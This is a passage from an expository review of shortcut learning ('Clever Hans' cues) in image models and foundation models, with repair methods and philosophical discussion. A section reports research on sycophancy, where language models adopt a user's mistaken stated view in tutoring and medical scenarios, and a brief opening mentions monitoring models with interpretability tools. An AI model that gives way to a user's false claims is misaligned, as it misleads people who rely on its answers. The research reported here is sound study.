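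The groups that develop these tools have become more modest about explaining a whole network. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long hoped to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but this proved difficult, and it now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

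Lindsey was more optimistic about translating internal activity into text, which was proving workable. Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use with systems based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

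## Do large pretrained models pass their cues on?

Many medical teams have too few images to train a large network from scratch. They start instead from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, mostly without labels for any particular task. The foundation model Φ turns an image x into an embedding, the list of numbers Φ(x). The team often leaves Φ unchanged and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings:

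f(x) = w · Φ(x) + b

The team's own labels determine w and b, but the classifier's only input is Φ(x). If the embedding records printed text clearly and the lungs only faintly, text becomes the easier feature for every classifier built on that embedding, whether the task is to find pneumonia or broken ribs. A cue in a foundation model can therefore spoil many tasks, not just one as in an ordinary network. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, calls foundation models a "single point of failure".

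### A COVID-19 classifier with an inherited weakness

The institute was describing *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence. Unsupervised learning means training without task labels. The researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. PubMedCLIP is adapted from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions.

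They deliberately combined sources in the way that had misled earlier COVID-19 models. The NIH supplied 2,597 X-rays, all negative, and a public collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative ones. Each accuracy reported below is the average of the accuracy on positive images and the accuracy on negative images, so the two groups count equally.

| Test images | Accuracy | Share of negative images called positive |
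|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub images only | 75.2% | 40% |

The overall score looked respectable because the classifier got every NIH image right, and these made up 45 of the 70 negative test images. The 40% false alarm rate comes from about ten errors on the other 25, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20% and 60%, though even 20% would mean many false alarms.

Heatmaps of the classifier's decisions highlighted annotations on the X-rays. The classifier treated marks in the upper right corner, which are typical of the NIH images, as evidence against COVID-19. The negative images from GitHub had different marks, and the classifier often labeled these images positive.

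This alone doesn't show that PubMedCLIP caused the problem. All the positive training images came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones from the NIH, so using the source would also have helped a network trained from scratch to classify them. Kauffmann and colleagues report no such network for comparison, but they did examine PubMedCLIP separately from the classifier.

### Explaining why two images look alike

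Relevance propagation divides a network's output among its input pixels, but a foundation model has no diagnosis to divide. The researchers therefore explained the similarity between two images, which they calculated by multiplying the embeddings number by number and adding up the products:

s(x, x′) = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

This similarity matters because their classifier can be written as a weighted sum of a new image's similarities to the training images. An X-ray that resembles the positive examples by this measure gets a higher score for COVID-19, whatever the reason for the resemblance.

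Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. Suppose the embedding is a single number. For the first X-ray it is 4, of which relevance propagation assigns 3 to a printed label and 1 to the lungs. For the second it is 5, with 3 from the label and 2 from the lungs. The similarity is 4 × 5 = 20, and BiLRP divides it like this:

| | Label in second image (3) | Lungs in second image (2) |
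|---|---|---|
| Label in first image (3) | 9 | 6 |
| Lungs in first image (1) | 3 | 2 |

The four scores sum to 20. The two labels together account for 9 and the two pairs of lungs for only 2, so the model treats these X-rays as alike mostly because of their labels. For a longer embedding, BiLRP makes one such table for each number and adds the tables together:

R(i, j) = Σₖ Rᵢₖ · R′ⱼₖ

Here Rᵢₖ is the share of the k-th number that comes from feature i in the first image, and R′ⱼₖ is the share from feature j in the second. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the researchers grouped pixels into patches and drew lines between the patches with the highest scores.

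For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the lines mostly joined text on one image to text on the other. The analysis did not require a record of where the images came from. It shows that PubMedCLIP responds to text, but because it relies on a small selection of pairs, it does not show how often text outweighs everything else.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues tested three general image models, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, on ordinary photographs to see whether the problem went beyond X-rays. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by making the embeddings of two altered crops of the same picture similar. The researchers trained small classifiers on each model to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, and compared them with a network trained on labelled images.

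BiLRP showed that CLIP matched images of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner, which the other two models did not use. In images of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people, and CLIP mainly to their faces.

The researchers then made each cue uninformative. They pasted a similar logo onto every truck. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and reweighted the species so that a person's presence no longer helped identify the fish.

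| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

When every truck had a logo, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other types of truck mistaken for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

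The fish result is harder to interpret. BarlowTwins lost 7.5 points on photographs with people, which fits the explanation. But on photographs without people, the network trained with labels lost 4.3 points, more than any of the three foundation models. That network may also have used people as a cue, or the photographs without people may be harder to classify.

### A defect detector that failed on better images

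The same study found a cue in anomaly detection, where a model learns from pictures of flawless products and flags whatever differs from them. The detector, D2Neighbors, measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between a new picture and the most similar training pictures. It isn't a neural network. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, it missed only 4% of defects.

The researchers then replaced their crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths out fine grain. The detector now missed 26% of defects, because its distances had included the grain as well as the defects. Suppose a scratch adds 7 to a bottle's distance, the grain adds 5, and the alarm sounds at 10. The scratched bottle scores 12 and sets off the alarm. If smoothing reduces the grain's contribution to 1, the same bottle scores 8 and passes.

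The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses a pretrained neural network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all the images, in both training and use, raised PatchCore's score to 0.96 and restored that of D2Neighbors to 0.93.

### Is the training method to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these cues come less from the data than from the way the models learn. Text in pictures helps CLIP match them with captions, so training strengthens its response to text. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching two crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, so the models can match them without learning anything about the fish. The defect detector had no labels showing that grain was unimportant.

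This plausibly explains why different models respond to different things in the same photograph. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The data for the final task matter too. CLIP's sensitivity to logos did harm because the garbage trucks in that task's training photographs tended to have one. If logos had been equally common on all trucks, a classifier would have gained nothing by using them.

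The researchers repaired CLIP itself instead of each classifier. They examined the feature maps in an early layer, which record where a pattern occurs in an image, and deleted those that responded most to text. Deleting five raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering accuracy on the original photographs. Deleting twenty lowered both scores to 81.2%. Every classifier later built on the repaired model would inherit the change, which is useful for recognizing trucks but undesirable for a task that requires reading. Whether a feature is a cue depends on the task, so nobody can say in general which features are cues in a model meant for many tasks.

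### The hospital in the tissue slide

The most thorough measurements of an inherited cue come from pathology. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so one hospital's slides may look more purple than another's. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small tissue images from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer.

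For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score they discuss, 0.74. A simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

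They also looked at cases where a classifier chose the wrong cancer type by majority vote among an image's neighbours. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours of the wrong type came from the same centre as the image. If the centre had made no difference, the figure would have been 20%.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed in June 2026. BIFOLD, which developed it with the company Aignostics and others, reports that simple classifiers could identify the hospital an image came from with 88 to 98% accuracy, using the embeddings of 20 models. In one example, a model classified a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. Aignostics uses the benchmark to promote its own foundation model, but other groups have found the same problem.

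Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, scored each image separately, since a good average can hide bad cases. For a tumour image, they measured the distance to similar tumours from other hospitals, and to similar normal tissue from the same hospital:

margin = (d(same hospital, other tissue) − d(other hospital, same tissue)) / (sum of the two distances)

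If the normal tissue is at a distance of 0.2 and the other hospital's tumours are at 0.3, the margin is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects the distances more than the tissue type does. On a set of lymph-node images, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but every model had a negative margin for some images, and the share of such images ranged from 9% to 99% across models.

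For comparison, the team included a model trained on ordinary photographs. It recognised tumours slightly less well than the pathology models, but its median margin was higher than those of 11 of them. Despite training on millions of tissue images, those 11 models were therefore no less sensitive to the hospital than the photograph model.

An embedding can contain information about which hospital an image came from without that information affecting any diagnosis, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested whether it affects diagnosis in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026). They trained classifiers on six foundation models while gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides. In a balanced example with two hospitals, each diagnosis would be split 50:50 between them at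 first, then 75:25, and finally 100:0. The test slides had no such link.

Accuracy generally fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger, but the size of the drop varied widely. On one set of breast-cancer slides, classifiers built on the models CONCH and KEEP remained accurate even when the link was very strong. Most other combinations of model and slide set became much less accurate. When each diagnosis comes from only one hospital, training doesn't penalise a classifier for relying on hospital cues, so high accuracy suggests that the foundation model made the tissue easier to use than those cues. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on four models that process whole slides. Averaged across the strengths of the link, the best model lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy and the worst lost 24.5%.

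Even so, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models coped better than conventional networks with realistic changes to the images, although making the models larger brought diminishing returns. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, also found foundation models more robust, but even the best lost 6 to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few such slides to the training set restored much of the lost accuracy.

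Repairing the foundation model could help here too. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models further training to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average score on PathoROB's version of the robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other tasks mostly improved. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the repaired models. The index measures how a model arranges its images, so Carretero's experiment would be worth repeating with the repaired models to see how much diagnoses benefit. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, on the finished embeddings, but it made results worse in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset.

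### Language models that follow the questioner

Language models can pick up cues from the person asking the question, as Hans did. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's adoption of a user's mistaken stated view.

*Check My Work?* (2025) uses a design close to Pfungst's. In a simulated lesson, a student asked a question and mentioned the right answer, a wrong answer, or no answer. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 68% of the time without a hint. A correct hint raised its accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. The accuracy of the full-sized models generally changed much less.

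*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested how well models diagnose simulated patients who insist on mistaken beliefs about their illness. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that held up comparatively well, lost 17.1 percentage points of accuracy after three turns of conversation. Two Llama models lost about 22 points at one level of patient belief. The patients' beliefs had the least effect on the newest models in the study, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Larger, newer and medically trained models all seem less susceptible, but the problem remains.

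Assistants may also learn sycophancy the way Hans learned to read cues. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that sycophancy is common among assistants trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement, much as carrots rewarded Hans for watching von Osten's head.

The comparison with Hans fails on ability, because he was nearly always wrong without his cue, whereas GPT-4.1-nano was usually right without a hint. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) shows this difference by having the model answer a medical question before the user challenges it with a false claim. If the model then drops a correct answer, it could evidently produce that answer unaided.

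A cue can also make a system look less capable than it is. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against underestimating a system as well as overestimating it, the mistake Hans's admirers made. Their example is an experiment in which dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward because they were following the container that had carried it. Later tests suggested that dogs could track hidden objects.

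A scientist who wants a language model's independent answer should therefore ask before mentioning a hypothesis, much as Pfungst hid the cards from the questioner. A hospital also needs to test the model with a suggested diagnosis in the prompt, because real patients will say what they think is wrong with them.

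## Can a model that follows a cue be corrected?

Kauffmann's team could repair CLIP by deleting feature maps because they already knew that text was the cue. Most repairs depend on similar knowledge. A team may have to identify which images contain the cue, supply images where the cue is misleading, or find an expert who can tell whether an altered image still shows the disease.

In the two-hospital example, someone could sort the 1,000 X-rays into four groups by recording the diagnosis and printed letter for each. The letter matches the diagnosis in the two large groups, and the two small groups contain the cue-conflicting cases. Researchers call these records group labels, and several methods for correcting a model use them.

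### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, so 100 conflicting cases count for little against 900 others. Sagawa and colleagues studied an alternative called Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the average penalty in whichever group has the highest one:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

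The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. The training program gives each group a weight. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × penalty), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to that group's weight.

Suppose the four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.5. The penalty is 0.1 in the two large groups and 2 in the two small ones. After one example from each group, each large group has a weight of about 0.14 and each small one about 0.36, so the conflicting cases count for more.

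Group DRO can fail when the network memorises its training data. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. On the celebrity photographs, Group DRO with the usual settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from memorising, Group DRO reached 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8%, so the penalty did not help by itself.

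### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper repair called deep feature reweighting. It treats the network as an embedding Φ(x) followed by a simple classifier, like the classifiers that teams build on foundation models:

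1. Train the network in the ordinary way, cue included.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, preferably images the network has not seen.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the embeddings of these images.

This can only work if the embedding contains information about the target, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it often does. They trained a network on bird pictures in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% on pictures of the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had evidently learned about birds but gave the background too much weight.

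These networks had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. But the team found something similar in networks trained from scratch on pairs of images like those of Shah and colleagues. When a simple digit always matched the label, the networks ignored the other image and got every conflicting pair in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, they could still classify pairs well by the other image if it showed a second digit or a piece of clothing. They did much less well with photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest of the three image types.

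The network can also lose the information before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Whether a special method is necessary

Kirichenko and colleagues compared their method with Group DRO and with the simple alternative of discarding training examples until all the groups are the same size and then training as usual. The third task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with words such as "never" as the cue.

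| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary training, balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

On the two image tasks, training on the balanced subset gave 86% and 92% of Group DRO's improvement. For Waterbirds, that subset can have included only about 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, since the smallest of the four groups has 56. On the sentence task, it gave only a quarter of Group DRO's improvement, so the choice of method matters there.

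Other evidence counts against the special methods. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later study by Izmailov and others, which found that the features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from Group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites several independent benchmarks with mixed results, some of which found that ordinary training matched or beat the best special methods. Fair comparisons are also hard to make, because nearly all the special methods use images with group labels to choose their settings, even when they don't train on them, and the ordinary networks in the table did not.

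The repairs can also lower average accuracy. Deep feature reweighting lowered it from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on hair colour, with the groups in their original proportions. If a hospital's future patients resembled the training data exactly, a similar drop in accuracy would mean about 40 more wrong answers per thousand. The repair is worthwhile if the link between cue and disease may change, or if errors on the rare group are especially harmful, such as missing a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet.

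### Removing the cue's direction

A third family of repairs changes the activations in one layer of the network. Anders and colleagues introduced it in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) as Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The idea is that a cue such as the letter shifts the activations in roughly the same direction in every image that contains it, so a team can find that direction and cancel the shift.

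One way to find it is to take images with the same diagnosis, some with the letter and some without, and subtract the average activations without the letter from the average activations with it. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (5, 5) with the letter and (2, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). If the images had different diagnoses, the difference would reflect signs of disease as well as the letter.

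The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces every image's activations a with

a′ = a − (v · a) v + (v · z) v

where z is the average without the letter. For an image with activations (7, 6), v · a is 9 and v · z is 2, so the correction subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (2.8, 0.4). All images now have the same value of 2 along the letter's direction, and later layers can't use it to tell them apart. Whatever lies at right angles to that direction stays as it was.

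The correction also removes any sign of disease that lies along v, and it changes images that never had the letter. If v is estimated from a few images, it may be wrong.

Right-reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and continues training with an extra penalty:

λ · (v · ∇f)²

Here ∇f lists how much the output f changes when each activation rises slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output is 2a₁ + a₂, then ∇f is (2, 1), v · ∇f is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. An output of 4a₁ − 3a₂ has no penalty, because moving the activations in the letter's direction doesn't change it.

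### Generating the missing examples

All these methods fail if the training data contain no conflicting cases, except that ClArC can manage if at least one class includes images both with and without the cue. In the early COVID-19 datasets with one source per diagnosis, neither class did. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a method that makes its own conflicting cases, called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

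1. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the model's answer.
2. A teacher, such as a doctor, compares the two versions and judges whether the target itself has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the procedure can start again.

With the X-rays, the generator might change the model's prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy" by erasing the letter. A radiologist would see that the lungs still show pneumonia, and the dataset would gain an image of pneumonia without a letter. Nobody has to know about the letter beforehand, and a radiologist who looks at a few pairs of original and edited images will probably discover it.

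The procedure also gives a way to decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues calculate the share of alterations that the teacher accepts as real changes to the target. That share approaches 100% if the generator can change the model's answer only by changing the lungs.

They argue that group labels become impractical when there are several cues. With two diagnoses, one cue makes four groups and three cues make 16, some of which may contain hardly any images. The generator can alter different features in different copies of the same image, so it can expose several cues at once.

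Correction depends heavily on the generator, which learns from the same biased images as the model. The editing tool RoentMod often enlarged the heart when prompted for a different condition, and a teacher would have trouble labelling such images.

### A comparison with eight conflicting images

Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs in their *Reproducibility study* of April 2026. Most earlier tests had hundreds of conflicting cases or more to train on. Most datasets in this study had 800 training images, including eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images for choosing settings, including two from each rare group.

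The five datasets had these targets and cues:

| Dataset | Target | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in lymph-node tissue | The colour tint of one hospital's slides |
| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle has begun to grow | Its size |

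The follicle images come from tests of whether chemicals given to rats damage the ovaries of their female offspring. The tests require counting the follicles at each stage of growth, and the correct sign of growth is extra layers of cells. In this dataset of 1,507 images, growth stage naturally correlated with follicle size, so the researchers did not alter the dataset.

They made two versions of each of the others. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of both classes. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the cue and only 2% of the other did, which left a single rare group. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups, so that each counts equally. The methods had correct group labels, though counterfactual distillation doesn't need them.

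| Dataset | Uncorrected | Counterfactual distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
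| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The three explanation-based methods, counterfactual distillation and the two ClArC methods, generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual distillation came first in six of the nine rows and was the only method to help much with hair colour. Its lead was smaller on the medical images. On the follicles it beat feature reweighting by 1.2 points, a gap that one or two of the roughly 150 test images could account for. It did not help on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why because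 they could not tell whether the altered tissue images were realistic.

This comparison is not an outside check, because Bender helped develop the winning method and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. The set-up also favoured the method in some ways. The teacher was a second network, trained on a balanced version of the data in which the cue was useless, and a team with such data could train its model on them directly. Using this network to stand in for a human expert is reasonable, but with four alterations for each of 1,000 images, a real expert would have to judge about 4,000 pairs. Marking the cue on the original images would take 1,000 judgements and give the other methods their group labels, provided that somebody knew what the cue was.

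Feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because the researchers refitted the last layer on images that the network had already trained on, so that every method had the same data. In most datasets they used only 32 images, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. Feature reweighting came second on the follicle dataset, where it had 372 images and the network still got 18% of them wrong. Group DRO also had to start from a network that already followed the cue, although it normally trains one from scratch.

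### When nobody has recorded the cue

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heatmaps into clusters. The method gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The labels were almost perfect for the squares. For the symmetric smiling data, the method put 30 images in the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot.

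In some of the failures, the method grouped tissue images by a black bar that covered part of a few slides, and celebrity images by background colour. These were probably real accidental cues in the small samples, so finding them is useful to someone looking for unsuspected cues. But a team that wants group labels for one particular cue needs the clusters to follow that cue.

Wrong labels did the most damage to RR-ClArC. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smiling data and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicle data, where it was less accurate than the uncorrected model.

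Even with correct labels, the researchers had trouble choosing settings. With two validation images in a rare group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. If a team tries 20 settings and each produces a model that guesses independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is above 99% (1 − 0.75²⁰). The ClArC methods have many settings to try, including which layer to correct. For the follicles, the researchers used the validation images to choose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test. A version that differed only in how it estimated the cue's direction would have scored 81.1%.

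A few dozen extra conflicting cases would therefore help both in training and in choosing the settings. A team that can collect them may be better off doing so before trying another algorithm.

### Repair or better data

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured how much effect a small number of such cases can have. They trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes and added a faint square to the corner of every photograph of a car. To measure reliance on the square, they then added it to 9,000 pictures of other things. The networks changed their answer for 33.5% of these pictures, compared with 1.2% before they had seen the square.

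They then continued training with 50 chosen pictures mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones. About half of the 50 showed other objects with the square, correctly labeled, and the rest showed cars without it. This lowered the share of changed answers by 23.4 percentage points. The same 50 pictures without any squares lowered it by 8.7 points, so contradicting the cue mattered more than the additional training. With 200 pictures, the reductions were 27.7 and 7.8 points, so more pictures without squares brought no further benefit. After training with the 50 targeted pictures, about 10% of answers still changed.

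Zhang and colleagues also simulated a scientific search, in which a program chose experiments and predicted where the best results lay. They selected 19 runs in which, after 332 observations, the program preferred a broad, easily found region to a narrow one that was better. Ten more observations at random places corrected none of these runs, while five from the narrow region corrected all 19. A laboratory that simply collects more data could therefore see no improvement. But the researchers knew which region to sample and which square to contradict, and they say their experiments offer no general way to find unknown errors.

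Better data collection can sometimes correct a model even when nobody knows which cue it follows. If every hospital contributes patients with and without the disease in similar proportions, hospital marks stop predicting the diagnosis, including marks that nobody has noticed. A repair aimed at the letter would leave those unnoticed marks in place. For a cue like the chest drain, the data would need more untreated patients, and a team that can't find enough of them would have to give more weight to the few it has.

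Refitting a last layer can also be much less effective than training the whole network on different data. Standard image networks tend to classify objects by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues report that one such network followed shape 21.4% of the time on pictures where shape and texture conflict. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. However, the network trained this way was less accurate on ordinary photographs than the original (60.3% compared with 76.0%).

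When new data are out of reach, a team may be able to clean the data it has. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, express each image as a sum of a few elements from a dictionary, such as short pen strokes, plus a small remainder:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each d is an element, and each α is the amount of that element in the image. An attribution method scores how much each element contributed to the network's output. The researchers then subtract the elements that contributed most in the area of the cue and retrain the network on the cleaned images.

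One test of the cleaning method used handwritten digits, with a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature added to every 6 in the training data. In the test data, the marks appeared equally often on all the digits. After cleaning, the networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on unmarked digits. Removing pixels or wave patterns instead tended to leave grey patches or distortions, and most of those methods did no better than the uncorrected network on the stripe and the dotted line.

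Cleaning the images has an advantage over correcting the network, because any model later trained on them will also be free of the cue. But in this test, Schnake and colleagues used a mask that showed exactly where each mark was. A person could draw such a mask for a hospital's letter on an X-ray, but not for a difference in contrast across the whole image.

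## Can science rely on an accurate model that nobody understands?

Cleaning the images or refitting the last layer removes a known cue, but the corrected network is still a black box and may follow another cue that nobody has looked for. How much this matters depends on what a scientist wants from the network. A weather service wants forecasts for conditions much like those of past years. A chemist choosing a new material needs predictions for something nobody has measured. A disease researcher may want to know why the disease occurs, which a correct prediction doesn't explain.

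### Predicting within known conditions

Weather forecasting is a good example of a field that can rely on an opaque model. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) describes a set of 32 networks that forecast four variables, such as the temperature near the ground, across the whole globe. Their designers used almost no knowledge of how weather works, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European centre, and later networks have beaten traditional computer models. Forecasters can measure how accurate such a network is without understanding it, because they can compare its forecasts with the actual weather within days.

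The philosopher Juan Durán and colleagues defend a general version of this idea, called computational reliabilism. They argue that people may trust a result if the method that produced it is usually correct, even if nobody can follow its steps. Tests against known answers, a history of success and the judgement of experts can all be evidence that a method is reliable.

It is hard to say exactly what the method is reliable at. Zech's pneumonia network was reliable at ranking X-rays from two hospitals mixed together, which no doctor has to do, but much less reliable at ranking those from either hospital alone. The network that detected collapsed lungs scored lower on patients without a chest drain, and only that score matters to a patient who has just arrived. A track record supports trust only for cases like those in the record, and people need some idea of what the network responds to before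 they can judge which cases are alike.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes when the stakes are high. Suppose a model for collapsed lungs adds up points, two for sudden chest pain and three for a chest drain. A doctor who read the list would notice the drain and could strike it out. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. The research on civil wars supports her, since the complex models lost their advantage over logistic regression once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. Her advice is harder to follow for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. People can also misread an interpretable model, for instance by taking a suppressor variable's large weight as a sign of disease.

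Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks how much control scientists keep over their work when they use such models. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had argued that computational methods push people away from the centre of science, because networks represent the world in ways that people may be unable to translate into their own terms. Ratti breaks control down into two conditions, both of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

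- Tracking: scientists can establish that a method meets the standards of their field.
- Tracing: at least one scientist can follow how the method arrived at its result.

A biologist who copies DNA in the laboratory can rely on accepted standards for each step and an accepted account of how the steps lead to the product. A network that classifies a scan by a stray mark fails the tracking condition because nobody can show that its answers depend on medically relevant features.

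But Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the problem, because opacity weakens control only for certain goals. Biologists who want a model to show how genes and proteins interact to cause a cancer must match its parts with parts of the cell, which they cannot do with a large model. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the types against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the training data and decide, for instance, whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, and they can give reasons for those choices.

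The tumour example is less reassuring than Ratti suggests. Like the models Dawood's team studied, a model might rely on a biomarker correlated with the one it is meant to predict. Its predictions would still match the laboratory measurements for most patients. Comparing predictions with measurements gives scientists control only if they look separately at the patients who have one biomarker without the other.

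### Letting the model suggest what to test

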